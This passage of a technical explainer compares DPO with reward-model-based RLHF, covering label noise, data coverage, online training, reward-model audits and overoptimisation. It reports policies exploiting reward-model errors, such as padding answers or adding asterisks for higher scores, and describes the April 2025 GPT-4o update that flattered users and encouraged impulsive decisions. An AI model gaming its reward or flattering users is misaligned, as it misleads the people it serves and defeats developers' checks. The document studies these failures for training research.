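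|---|---|---|---|
| Summarisation, 20% | 0.72 | 0.33 | 61.6% |
| Summarisation, 40% | 0.56 | 0.41 | 61.1% |
| Dialogue, 20% | 0.54 | 0.39 | 65.1% |
| Dialogue, 40% | 0.52 | 0.50 | 40.6% |

(Ties count as neither wins nor losses, so PACMR-DPO still won more often than it lost in the last row.)

A much simpler rule, which weights each pair by the probability that the policy assigns to its label, did about as well as the trained network in some tests. On summarisation with 30% of labels flipped, the simpler rule won 61.5% of comparisons with DPO, and the network won 61.1%.

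All these methods use the policy's own rankings to identify labels that may be wrong, so errors in the rankings can lead them to misjudge labels. If a policy has wrongly learned to prefer short responses, correct labels that favour longer ones will look like errors. Luo and colleagues' theory therefore requires the initial DPO fit to point in roughly the right direction. They note that a minority of flipped labels can break this condition if the flips depend on features of the responses.

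### Distilling a reward model into the policy

A developer can also keep a reward model's protection against single bad labels without using reinforcement learning. In reward-model distillation, the developer fits a reward model as usual, then trains the policy so that the gap between two implicit rewards matches the gap between the reward model's scores for the same responses:

$$\Big(\big[\hat r(x,y_1) - \hat r(x,y_2)\big] - \big[r_\phi(x,y_1) - r_\phi(x,y_2)\big]\Big)^2$$

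Every pair now has a finite target for the difference between its log ratios. If the reward model's scores differ by 0.754 and $\beta = 0.1$, the loss is lowest when the log ratios differ by 7.54 nats, and pushing them further apart raises it. If the reward model has learned from the rest of the data to rank a mislabelled pair correctly, the policy learns the correct order too, because it is trained on the scores instead of the label. The scores can be averaged over several reward models, and the responses being scored don't need human labels.

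Distillation passes on whatever the reward model has learned, including any flipped labels it has memorised and any bias towards short responses. But early stopping, averaging and checking are benefits of having a reward model, and distillation lets a developer get them all without running PPO.

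## Which comparisons should be collected, and from which model's responses?

The most useful comparisons are usually between responses that the current policy recently wrote. DPO's loss depends only on the responses in its pairs, so training can move probability to responses nobody compared, even if every label is right. In a 2025 experiment on Llama 3.1 8B, DPO on pairs the model had recently generated did far better than DPO on pairs from the starting model, and about as well as reinforcement learning. But new pairs have to be labeled, and a team with only a fixed dataset may not be able to get those labels.

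### Responses nobody compared

In reinforcement learning, coverage means how well a dataset represents the responses a policy might produce. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) worked out how much coverage DPO and RLHF each need in *The Importance of Online Data*. They assumed the compared responses came from the reference model, and measured coverage by the ratio $\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$, which is large when a policy often writes a response the reference model rarely writes.

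Global coverage means that this ratio stays below some constant $C$ for every response and every possible policy. Local coverage requires this only for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference model. Song and colleagues prove that if the learned reward has an average squared error of $\epsilon$ on responses from the reference model, the trained policy falls short of the optimum by at most on the order of $C\sqrt{\epsilon}$. The bound for DPO uses the global constant, while the bound for RLHF uses the local constant, which is never larger and may be far smaller.

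For a real language model, the global constant is enormous. If the reference model would pick each token of a 100-token response half the time, the ratio for a policy that always gives this response is $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$. A guarantee multiplied by that number is useless. The local constant can also be very large, so the theorem doesn't ensure that RLHF will do well in practice.

The proof that DPO needs global coverage uses three responses, of which the reference model generates only the first two. If the implicit rewards of those two both fall by $\delta$ from their values under the optimal policy, the difference between them doesn't change, so the DPO loss stays at its minimum. But both probabilities are multiplied by $e^{-\delta/\beta}$, and the probability they lose goes to the third response, which was never compared. With $\beta = 0.1$, this moves 9.5% of the probability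 when $\delta = 0.01$ and 63% when $\delta = 0.1$. The example works with finite rewards, whereas a similar one from Xu and colleagues needed one response to win every time.

RLHF avoids this because it computes the KL penalty on the policy's own samples. If the reward model's scores stay between $-R$ and $R$, the trained policy's KL divergence from the reference model can't exceed $2R/\beta$, because beyond that the reference model would have a higher reward after the penalty. With $R = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the limit is 20 nats.

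Song and colleagues therefore tried adding the same protection to DPO. Their method, HyPO, trains on the fixed pairs as usual but also samples from the policy and applies a KL penalty to those samples, which requires no new labels. On Reddit summaries with Pythia-2.8B, HyPO raised the win rate from 44.4% to 50.5% and cut the KL divergence from 69 to 49. Published PPO results on the task were still better.

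Song and colleagues also summarise two experimental studies from 2024. In *Understanding the Performance Gap between Online and Offline Alignment Algorithms*, Tang and colleagues tested several explanations for why online methods outperform offline ones and concluded that training a high-quality policy requires on-policy sampling. In *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, Tajwar and colleagues favoured combining on-policy samples with a loss, such as DPO's, that contrasts good and bad responses.

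### When the chosen response loses probability

The DPO loss can fall even as the chosen response becomes less likely, an effect called likelihood displacement. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) showed in *Unintentional Unalignment* that a single gradient step can cause it.

Whether this does harm depends on which responses gain the probability. Song and colleagues give an example in which the right response gains it. Each of three responses has two numerical features: A is (1, 0), B is (½, ½) and C is (0, 1). The policy's score for a response is a weighted sum of its features, so B's score is always halfway between those of A and C. Annotators have compared only A and B.

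| Response | True reward | In the data? | Reference model | After DPO, $\beta = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | Yes | 33.3% | 0.01% |
| B | 5.5 | Yes | 33.3% | 1.1% |
| C | 10 | No | 33.3% | 98.9% |

(The paper prints the two reward weights the other way round, which would make C the worst response. Its conclusion requires the order used here.)

The labels imply that B's reward is 4.5 units higher than A's, and the shared features imply that C's is higher than B's by the same amount. DPO therefore correctly lowers the probability of B, the chosen response, from 33% to 1%.

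The result is much worse when responses share no features. Song and colleagues simulated 500 unrelated responses and compared only half of them. DPO increased the average probability of the other half, although it had no information about which of those were good. A language model is somewhere between these two cases. It generalises from one response to another, but later work by Razin and colleagues on paraphrases suggests that DPO's implicit reward does so less reliably than in the linear example.

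### Unbalanced pair counts

Good coverage doesn't guarantee a good policy. *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) gives an example in which the reference model produces every response equally often, annotators compare every pair, and DPO still makes the policy worse.

The example has three responses, with true rewards of 2 for the best, 1 for the middling and 0 for the worst. The policy has one adjustable number, $\theta$, and its probabilities are proportional to $e^{-\theta}$ for the best response, $e^{\theta}$ for the middling and 1 for the worst. At the start $\theta = 0$, so each response has a probability of one third and the average reward is 1. The policy can't rank the responses in their true order, because raising $\theta$ above 0 puts the middling response above the worst but also puts the best below the worst.

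Suppose the dataset has 5 comparisons of the middling response with the best, 5 of the best with the worst, and 50 of the middling with the worst.

| Pair counts | $\theta$ | Middling | Best | Worst | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% | 1 |
| 5, 5 and 50 | 0.40 | 47% | 21% | 32% | 0.895 |
| 10, 10 and 10 | −0.43 | 21% | 48% | 31% | 1.17 |

With the unbalanced counts, DPO ranks the best response last and lowers the average reward. With equal counts it ranks the best response first.

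The gradient at $\theta = 0$ shows why. The calculation uses $\beta = 1$, which reproduces the reported values of $\theta$. People prefer the middling response to the worst 73.1% of the time, while the untrained policy's implicit rewards predict 50%. The 50 middling-worst pairs contribute $50 \times 0.231 = 11.6$ towards raising $\theta$, and the other two groups contribute 2.3 and 1.9 towards lowering it. The contributions would cancel with about 18 middling-worst pairs. Collecting more labels in the same proportions wouldn't help, because the labels in the example already match people's true preferences exactly.

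A separate reward model could give each response its own score and fit all three comparisons, however often each appears in the data. Reinforcement learning would then lower $\theta$, even though the policy has only one parameter. This is an example of Shi and colleagues' result that RLHF has the advantage when the policy is too limited and the reward model isn't.

Real policies have billions of parameters, and it is unclear how often unbalanced pair counts harm them. Gopalan and colleagues propose AuxDPO, which gives each training response an adjustable offset to absorb the part of the reward that the policy can't represent. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. AuxDPO scored 39.3%, DPO 27.1% and the untuned model 25.4%. These runs didn't vary the pair counts, so they don't show that imbalance caused DPO's lower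 score.

Annotators can keep the counts equal by ranking several responses to each prompt, as InstructGPT's labellers did, because a full ranking contains every pair exactly once.

### Online and iterative DPO

DPO can also train on responses from the changing policy. The training program repeats four steps:

1. Sample. A copy of the policy, called the generator, writes several responses to each prompt in a batch.
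2. Label. A person or another model picks a chosen and a rejected response for each prompt.
3. Update. The program takes a DPO step on the new pairs.
4. Synchronise. After every $s$ updates, the program copies the policy's current weights into the generator.

With $s = 1$, the method is online DPO. If the program never synchronises, it is offline DPO on the starting model's responses. Iterative DPO usually synchronises after a full pass through the prompts, and semi-online DPO can synchronise much more often.

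The choice of labeller matters as much as the schedule. Human labellers supply new information about human preferences, but they can't label a batch between one update and the next, so they suit iterative rounds with long gaps. A judge model (a language model prompted to compare responses) can keep up with training, but the policy then learns the judge's preferences. A reward model can also keep up, but it may score the policy's newest responses inaccurately, and using one gives up DPO's main simplification, which is that it doesn't need a separate reward model. For maths problems, a program can label responses by checking the answers.

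*Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared these schedules on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. It also tested GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a relative of PPO that samples a group of responses to each prompt and rewards those that score above the group's average. In the chat runs, an off-the-shelf reward model scored the responses, and DPO trained on the best and worst of them. In the maths runs, an answer checker labelled the responses.

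| Training | Math500 | NuminaMath | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 33.9 | 27.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 36.4 | 53.2 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO, $s = 100$ | 58.9 | 39.3 | – | – |
| Semi-online DPO, $s = 10$ | 57.2 | 39.4 | 81.6 | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO, $s = 5$ | – | – | 78.7 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 39.6 | 83.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 38.8 | 75.2 | 54.3 |

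(The first two benchmarks test maths and the last two test chat, with GPT-4 judging AlpacaEval 2 and GPT-4o judging Arena-Hard.)

This comes close to separating the effect of the algorithm from the effect of fresh responses, though with GRPO in place of PPO. Online DPO and GRPO used the same scorer and both trained on fresh responses, and neither was consistently better. Offline DPO trailed online DPO on every benchmark, by 30 points on AlpacaEval 2. So using fresh responses mattered more than the choice of loss.

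In Xu and colleagues' dialogue experiment, iterative DPO closed only about 60% of the gap between offline DPO and PPO. This may be partly because it sampled responses less often than PPO.

How old the responses can safely be depends on the task. In maths, synchronising every 100 updates worked as well as synchronising after every update. In chat, that schedule was too unstable to use, and even with $s = 10$ the Arena-Hard score was closer to offline DPO's than to online DPO's. Lanchantin and colleagues describe semi-online and online DPO as similar, which seems to overstate the similarity on Arena-Hard.

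The online chat results call for caution because the reward model scored long responses higher, and the policy's responses grew longer during training. Lanchantin and colleagues therefore used a length-adjusted reward to choose which checkpoint to keep. All their runs started from the same model, so the exact gaps may not carry over to other models.

In online training on maths, responses could collapse to very short ones if the reference model stayed fixed. Updating the reference model together with the generator reduced this risk. Likelihood displacement, a fall in the probabilities of the chosen responses, was minor, and adding a loss term to keep those probabilities up brought no benefit.

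### Which responses and prompts to label

Most developers who collect new pairs sample both responses from the current policy. *PILAF* (Feng, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2025) argues that this wastes labels, because an update on such pairs doesn't move the policy in the direction that most improves the true objective.

In the theoretical version of the method, at least half of the pairs contain one response from an exaggerated policy and one from a more cautious policy. The exaggerated policy multiplies the current policy's probability for each response by $e^{\hat r}$, where $\hat r$ is the implicit reward, and the cautious policy multiplies it by $e^{-\hat r}$. Suppose training has raised a response's log-probability by 5 nats and $\beta = 0.1$. Before the probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1, the exaggerated policy makes that response 1.65 times as likely as the current policy does,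 and the cautious policy makes it less likely by the same factor. Annotators therefore judge the changes training has made so far.

Feng and colleagues report that PILAF cut annotation and computation costs by more than 40% in iterative DPO. They used a reward model in place of human annotators, whose labels would be less consistent, so the saving in a real project could differ.

A developer can also choose which prompts to label. Guo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, sampled five responses to each prompt and used a reward model to estimate $p$, the probability that an annotator would prefer one response to another. A prompt's preference variance is the average of $(p - 0.5)^2$ over all pairs of its responses. It is zero if the responses are equally good, 0.205 if every pair differs by 3 units of reward, and never more than 0.25.

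The size of a prompt's DPO gradient is provably at most a constant times the cube root of its preference variance. A prompt that always gets much the same answer, such as "Are you an AI assistant?", can therefore change the policy very little. This is only an upper bound, so high variance doesn't ensure a useful update.

To test this, Guo and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on UltraFeedback's own pairs, using either all the prompts or the 10% with the highest preference variance.

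| Training data | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2, raw | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.8 | 24.2 | 21.3 |
| All prompts | 32.5 | 36.4 | 28.8 |
| Top 10% of prompts | 34.3 | 37.0 | 30.3 |

GPT-4 produced UltraFeedback's labels, though Guo and colleagues call them human. The 10% subset did better on all three measures, by 0.6 to 1.8 points. The researchers give no error bars and, more importantly, didn't train on a random 10% of the prompts. A random subset might have done nearly as well, since much of a large preference dataset may be redundant.

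The other experiments did include random subsets, but of half the data. On UltraFeedback, training on the half of the prompts with the highest preference variance gave a score of 36.2 on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2, compared with 34.9 for a random half and 34.8 for the bottom half. With prompts from Chatbot Arena, the gap between the top half and a random half was wider, at 36.2 against 33.6. Selecting prompts by preference variance therefore probably helps, but the benefit is modest.

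In Lanchantin and colleagues' maths runs, pairing every correct response to a prompt with every incorrect one worked about as well as picking one of each at random.

*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) proposes that preference tuning can improve a model using pairs of weak responses, as long as one is better than the other. In Song and colleagues' linear example, comparing responses worth 1 and 5.5 taught the policy to produce one worth 10. For this to work, the difference between the two weak responses has to point towards a good one. Ivison and colleagues' results are consistent with the hypothesis, because pairs written by weaker models trained their policy about as well as pairs from stronger ones. But they grouped the models by strength relative to one another, so the weaker models' responses weren't necessarily worse than what the policy could already write.

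### Working with a fixed dataset

A team that has bought or borrowed its comparisons can first check how closely the responses match its own model's. It can compare the reference model's log-probabilities for those responses with the log-probabilities for the model's own samples on the same prompts. If the dataset's responses are much less likely, fine-tuning on the chosen ones before DPO should help, as it did in Xu and colleagues' safety experiment. The team can also add HyPO's KL penalty, which requires only prompts.

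During training, the team should track the probabilities of the chosen responses as well as the loss. If those probabilities fall, the team should sample from the policy and read its responses, but not necessarily stop training, since the right policy may favour responses that aren't in the data. Some variants, such as DPOP, penalise any fall in the chosen response's probability, which would have held the policy back from the best answer in the linear example.

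A team with a fixed dataset can't add missing comparisons, but it can reweight the existing ones. In the three-response example, weighting each of the 50 middling-worst pairs by 0.1 has the same effect as equal counts, and the failure disappears. Real datasets rarely repeat the same response, so a team would have to group responses by type, such as refusals or one-line answers, and check whether one kind of comparison dominates. This approach is extrapolated from a toy problem, so it would be sensible to test the reweighted data against the original.

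A reward model gives a team most of the benefit of fresh responses without new human labels. The team can train one on its fixed pairs or download one, then use it to label samples for semi-online DPO. A reward model trained only on the fixed pairs will probably bring a smaller gain than Lanchantin and colleagues found, because they used an existing model trained on other data. In Swamy and colleagues' test, where the fixed pairs already came from the policy's starting model, a single round of relabelled samples added almost nothing. The method should help more when the fixed pairs came from other models, provided the reward model can still judge the policy's responses.

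Selecting prompts by preference variance is more useful before a team buys labels than after. It requires a reward model and five sampled responses per prompt, and if the team already has all the labels, it mainly saves training time. A cheap dataset can still be useful when weaker models wrote the responses, as long as the labels reliably identify the better response in each pair.

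## When is a separate reward model worth keeping?

A separate reward model is worth keeping when a team will use it repeatedly, on responses close to those it was trained on, and can pay for new labels to keep it accurate. A smaller advantage is that the team can test it before training any policy. Testing finds only the faults the team checks for, and a reward model that passes can still give high scores to bad responses when a policy is trained hard against it. Direct methods have a similar problem, since DPO training can also continue past the point where responses stop improving.

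### Uses beyond one training run

A trained reward model can score any response to any prompt without a new human label. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) lists its main uses as reinforcement learning, online versions of DPO, filtering training data, and choosing among responses at inference time.

Best-of-N sampling needs no further training. The program draws, say, 16 responses from a finished model and returns the one with the highest score.

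To filter data, a team might sample several responses to each prompt and keep those the reward model scores highest as examples for supervised fine-tuning. The team should compare scores only between responses to the same prompt, because adding a constant to all of a prompt's scores doesn't change the Bradley-Terry loss. A fixed cutoff, such as discarding every response that scores below 3, may remove whole prompts instead of bad responses.

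The same reward model can also help tune several policies, such as a large model and a small one, or compare two releases. If both releases answer the same prompts, the constants cancel in the average difference between their scores. But the comparison is unfair if one release was trained against this reward model, because training will have favoured any responses that the model wrongly scores highly. A second reward model, fitted to different labels, gives a fairer comparison, although the two may share some errors.

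A DPO user can score responses with the implicit reward, but this requires running both the policy and the reference model, and it usually ranks unseen responses less accurately than a separate reward model does.

### A labelling budget

Suppose a team labels 50,000 pairs to train its first model and later releases three updates. If it labels 50,000 new pairs for each update, it needs 200,000 in total. If the team instead fits a reward model to the first 50,000 pairs and refreshes that model with 10,000 new ones before each update, it needs 80,000.

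The saving of 120,000 labels depends on whether a refresh that small keeps the reward model accurate on the new policy's responses. If each refresh takes 40,000 labels, the total is 170,000 and most of the saving is lost.

The comparison is also slightly unfair to DPO, because a DPO user could add 10,000 fresh pairs to the old 50,000 before each update and also use 80,000 labels in total. But DPO would then train mostly on responses from older models, whereas the reward model can label as many of the current policy's responses as the team wants to sample. Lanchantin and colleagues' results suggest that this difference matters, since DPO did much better on fresh responses than on responses from the starting model.

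Before paying for a full refresh, the team can label 1,000 pairs of the new policy's responses and count how many the old reward model ranks correctly. If accuracy is around 75%, the standard error of the change from an earlier test of the same size is about 2 points, so a fall of 4 points or more is probably real. The fall may still come from harder pairs rather than the reward model, because two responses from a better policy can be harder to tell apart. Harder pairs are the more likely explanation if a second annotator also agrees with the first less often than before.

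### Why reward models go stale

A reward model's weights stay fixed after training, but the responses it scores change as the policy trains. If longer answers were usually better in its training data, the reward model may learn that longer is always better, and a policy trained against it will move towards lengths where this is no longer true. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) give this example in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* and report seeing optimised policies write very long answers when a short one would have been better.

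The right answer to a question can also change. A reward model that learned to score a response naming Ramaphosa as South Africa's president above one naming Zuma will keep doing so after the country has another president.

Measuring the first problem with human judges would take a huge number of labels, so Gao and colleagues used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model instead. They had it label 100,000 comparisons and trained smaller reward models on 90,000 of them. When they then trained a policy against one of the smaller models, the gold model's score rose and then fell, while the smaller model's score kept rising.

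Let $d$ be the square root of the policy's KL divergence from its starting point. For reinforcement learning, the gold score closely followed

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \ln d)$$

where $a$ and $b$ are fitted constants. The score peaks when $\ln d = a/b - 1$. For best-of-N, the curve was $d\,(a' - b'd)$, which peaks at $d = a'/2b'$.

Refreshing the reward model delays the fall in true reward. If a team covers the same total distance $d$ in $k$ equal stages, each with a new reward model, the formula gives $b\,d \ln k$ more true reward. The table uses made-up constants, $a = 1$ and $b = 0.4$, and assumes an initial reward model and three refreshes ($k = 4$), as in the budget above.

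| KL divergence, one-stage equivalent ($d^2$) | Gold score, one reward model | Gold score, four in turn |
|---|---|---|
| 5 nats | 1.52 | 2.76 |
| 20 nats | 1.79 | 4.27 |
| 80 nats | 1.11 | 6.07 |
| 150 nats | −0.03 | 6.77 |

The last column probably overstates the benefit of refreshing the reward model, because it assumes that each new reward model is as good near its own starting point as the first one was, and that the distances add up. Gao and colleagues didn't test either assumption, and they expect the formula to fail when the stages become too short.

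The formula doesn't show how many labels a refresh needs either. More data gave better gold scores, but *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues found no explicit law for dataset size. They did find that more training on old labels doesn't replace new ones. Four passes over the same comparisons did no better than one pass, while a single pass over four times as many comparisons did substantially better.

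### Choosing a reward model by its benchmark score

A team can avoid collecting the first 50,000 labels by downloading a reward model, and a benchmark seems the natural way to choose one. RewardBench 2 has 1,865 prompts in six domains: factual accuracy, precise instructions, maths, safety, staying on topic, and questions with several equally good answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. In the first five, the reward model must score one right response above three wrong ones, so random guessing would succeed 25% of the time. Most prompts came from real users and had not appeared in earlier tests. Reward models scored about 20 points lower than on the first RewardBench.

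The benchmark predicted best-of-N results well. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each choose among 16 responses from the same 8-billion-parameter model, on seven sets of tasks. The reward models' benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the average quality of their choices. Scores on the maths prompts predicted results on maths and coding tasks especially well. An older benchmark, *RM-Bench* (2024), had also predicted best-of-N results in maths and code.

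Results after reinforcement learning were much harder to predict. Malik and colleagues ran PPO with 17 reward models, starting from the supervised fine-tuned version of Tülu 3 8B.

| Model | Average over nine tasks |
|---|---|
| Starting policy | 54.1 |
| DPO on the preference data used for the reward models | 60.3 |
| PPO, well-matched reward models scoring 49.8 to 68.5 on the benchmark | Close to the DPO result |
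| PPO, mismatched reward models | Much lower, often no improvement |

The best PPO run beat DPO, but the comparison favours PPO because Malik and colleagues reported the best checkpoint across many settings for each reward model. Among well-matched reward models, a low benchmark score was a useful warning of poor PPO results, but a high score had no clear advantage over a middling one. This fits Ivison and colleagues' finding that reward models with quite different benchmark accuracy produced similarly good policies. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) even reports a negative correlation between scores on the first RewardBench and RLHF results among the top models.

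Some of the mismatched reward models had learned from prompts unlike those used in PPO. The others started from a different model than the policy, and this mismatch did the most harm, even though the two models were similar. The policy was a Tülu fine-tune of Llama 3.1 8B, and these reward models came from Meta's instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1. So a reward model may stop being useful when a team merely redoes its fine-tuning.

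Reward-model errors do less harm in best-of-N than in PPO because best-of-N only picks from an unchanged model's responses. Its KL divergence from that model is at most $\ln N - (N-1)/N$, or 1.8 nats for 16 samples. PPO keeps changing the policy, so the reward model must score responses further from the original ones. This explains why PPO is the harder test, but not why a shared starting model matters so much. Malik and colleagues don't establish the mechanism for that effect.

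They advise copying a good reward model's training recipe instead of downloading its weights. The team in the budget example would therefore train a new reward model whenever it changes the policy's starting model. It can reuse all its saved comparisons, so this requires more training but not necessarily more labels. The comparisons may therefore remain useful longer than any one reward model, and a team using DPO can keep them too.

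### Tests to run before training a policy

In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) count the loss of an explicit, inspectable reward model as a drawback of DPO. The simplest way to inspect a reward model is to change a single thing about a response and see how the score changes.

| Property | Responses to compare | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
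| Length | The same answer with and without filler | Filler raises the score |
| Flattery | A user insists Zuma is still president; one response agrees and one corrects the mistake | Agreement scores higher |
| Refusals | A refusal and a helpful answer, for dangerous prompts and for harmless ones | The refusal loses on dangerous prompts or wins on harmless ones |
| Treatment of groups | The same answer with the name of the group changed | The score depends on the group |

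The length test is still needed when the training data is balanced. Christian and colleagues summarise earlier work in which researchers attributed the length bias of language models to the reward models used to train them. The bias usually appeared even when the researchers had balanced the data.

The refusal test needs both prompts that a model should refuse and prompts that it shouldn't. Each safety item in RewardBench 2 has one refusal and three responses that comply, so a reward model that always scored refusals highest would do very well on these items. According to *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, the first RewardBench included both kinds of prompt.

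Some reward models score each criterion separately and then combine the scores. Suppose one response scores 2 for accuracy and 0 for friendliness, and another scores 0.5 and 2. With equal weights, the second wins by 2.5 to 2. A developer who has the separate scores can see that friendliness outweighed accuracy, which the totals alone don't show, and can change the weights.

### What audits have found

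Matched pairs test only what the auditor thinks of. Christian and colleagues looked for surprises by having ten leading open reward models score every possible one-token answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The models had 2 to 27 billion parameters and were built on either Google's Gemma 2, which has a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens, or Meta's Llama 3, which has about 128,000.

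Two reward models from the same developer ranked words very differently. The one built on Gemma scored words such as "love", "wonder" and "hope" highest, and its lowest scores went mostly to slurs and words for violence. The one built on Llama scored "freedom" highest. Its lowest scores went mostly to fragments of computer code, but "homosexuals" had the second-lowest score in its vocabulary.

A low score for one word is ambiguous, since very few words are sensible answers to that question. Christian and colleagues therefore compared the models' rankings with those from a website where volunteers had ranked more than 7,000 topics by choosing between two at a time. The volunteers ranked "Black people" about 203rd, while the reward models ranked it 6,591st on average. The volunteers don't represent the public, but such a large gap would justify a closer look before training a policy. Christian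 and colleagues suspect that harmlessness training is responsible, because group names appear so often in rejected responses, but they didn't test this.

The ten models also disagreed with one another. On the volunteers' topics, the average rank correlation (Kendall's tau) between two reward models was 0.55. Ignoring ties, this means two models ordered about 78% of topic pairs the same way. The correlation between reward models and volunteers was 0.29, or agreement on about 65% of pairs. A team can't assume that well-ranked reward models are interchangeable.

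Some of these differences come from pretraining. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) used 54 versions of the question and word lists compiled by psychologists. On positive versions of the question, reward models built on Llama ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success", relatively high, while those built on Gemma favored words about relationships, such as "friends". The underlying language models' probabilities differed in the same way, even in models without instruction tuning.

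To rule out differences in the preference data, the researchers trained their own reward models on Llama and Gemma with identical data and settings. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the Llama and Gemma models narrowed during the first third of training and then stopped shrinking. In further runs, roughly 100,000 comparisons largely removed the gap, but reward models built on Qwen still differed from the other two.

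The 100,000 figure comes from small models, with 2 or 3 billion parameters, and single-word answers, so it isn't a general rule. But a reward model trained on 50,000 labels may reflect more than those labels. Malik and colleagues found that skills also carry over from the base model. On maths, their reward models built on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 beat even those built on 70-billion-parameter Llama models.

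Reward models and DPO policies both inherit tendencies from the pretrained models they start from, so this inheritance is not a reason to drop the reward model. However, a reward model from a different model family than the policy can introduce a second set of tendencies into training.

### The GPT-4o rollback

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. It began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains such models on several reward signals, each with its own weight. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

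OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users' ratings can favour agreeable answers. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

To see how a change in weights could have this effect, suppose the main signal scores an honest response 1 point above a flattering one, and the user signal scores the flattering response 1.5 points above the honest one. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the honest response wins by $0.8 - 0.3 = 0.5$. With equal weights, it loses by 0.25. Neither signal has changed, so a team that audits each one separately would miss the problem. To catch it, the team needs to test the weighted total that the policy will train on.

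Separate signals helped OpenAI name a likely cause afterwards, but they didn't prevent the release. OpenAI had run no specific test for sycophancy before launch. Its general evaluations looked good, and a small trial suggested that users liked the model. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway. Testing the combined reward for sycophancy might have caught the problem earlier, but this is speculation, because OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and reported no experiment that retrained the model without the user signal.

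### Passing an audit does not prevent overoptimisation

A developer can't tell from a reward score alone whether accuracy, length or a familiar phrase produced it. Scoring every possible answer helps show what the model rewards only when answers are extremely short, because the Llama vocabulary already allows about 16 billion two-token answers.

For longer answers, Christian and colleagues used an algorithm that repeatedly swaps tokens to raise the score. With the Gemma reward model described above, the single token "LOVE" scored 4.6, but the algorithm found a three-token answer that scored 9.0 by adding asterisks, which many programs use to mark bold text. It also found high-scoring strings that weren't grammatical. Such a search can reveal faults that no one would have thought to test for, but it can't rule out others.

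Even a careful audit of typical responses can miss errors that training will exploit. Suppose a reward model wrongly gives its highest score to one response in 10,000. An auditor who reads 1,000 random responses has a 90% chance of seeing no such responses, but best-of-N with 10,000 samples will return one 63% of the time. Reinforcement learning may make such a response common after sampling it only a few times.

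Gao and colleagues' results suggest that larger reward models and more comparisons can reduce the damage, since both gave higher gold scores. A larger policy gained less from training, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, so it didn't exploit the reward model any faster. The KL penalty acted like early stopping and didn't raise the gold score reached at a given divergence, though the researchers warn that this could depend on their settings.

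Their curves are also optimistic in one respect, because the gold model labelled every pair consistently and its score counted as the truth. In practice, annotators' choices can differ from what people want, and optimising a reward model fitted to those choices adds further error.

The curve also appears when there is no separate reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They tried DPO, IPO and SLiC, a direct method whose loss stops widening the gap between two responses once it is large enough. They ran each method with seven values of $\beta$ and used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

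With all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell as the policy moved further from the reference model. When $\beta$ was low enough to allow large moves, most runs peaked a quarter of the way through the first pass over the data. The 1-billion-parameter model deteriorated almost at once. IPO was the least affected, and with the largest model it showed little or no decline.

Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also fitted these win rates, but this isn't evidence of one shared law, because a simple quadratic in $d$ fitted about as well. The causes also differ, since reinforcement learning moves the policy toward responses that the reward model scores wrongly, while DPO can shift probability to responses that nobody compared.

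DPO's training statistics don't show when to stop training. Neither the loss nor the accuracy of the implicit reward had much relation to the win rate. Developers using PPO have a similar problem, because the reward they are optimising keeps rising after quality has begun to fall. Under either method, someone has to judge samples from several checkpoints. A separate reward model that wasn't used in training can help, provided people check some of its judgements.

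### What can be inspected under DPO

Someone using DPO can inspect the preference data before training to check, for example, how often the longer response won, how often a response that agreed with the user won, and which groups are named mostly in rejected responses. They can also fit a small reward model to the pairs, test it and discard it. This gives some idea of which patterns a network will learn from the labels, but not exactly what DPO will learn, because its implicit reward generalises differently.

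After DPO, the user can run the matched-response tests on the implicit reward. Each test should use several wordings, since the score is sensitive to exact wording. Rafailov and colleagues measured how well a response's length alone predicted its implicit reward. Length explained more of the variation in implicit reward for the smallest model and for models that stayed close to the reference model. The same measurement is a quick check on any new DPO model, but a length-corrected version of DPO still overoptimised in their study.

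Searching the implicit reward for surprising tokens requires one adjustment, because a token can have a large log ratio even if the model will almost never write it. For example, a token whose probability rises from one in a billion to one in a million has a log ratio of 6.9 nats. Christian and colleagues (2026) multiply each log ratio by the average of the token's two probabilities, which gives this token a score of about 0.000003, compared with 0.22 for a token that rises from 10% to 30%.

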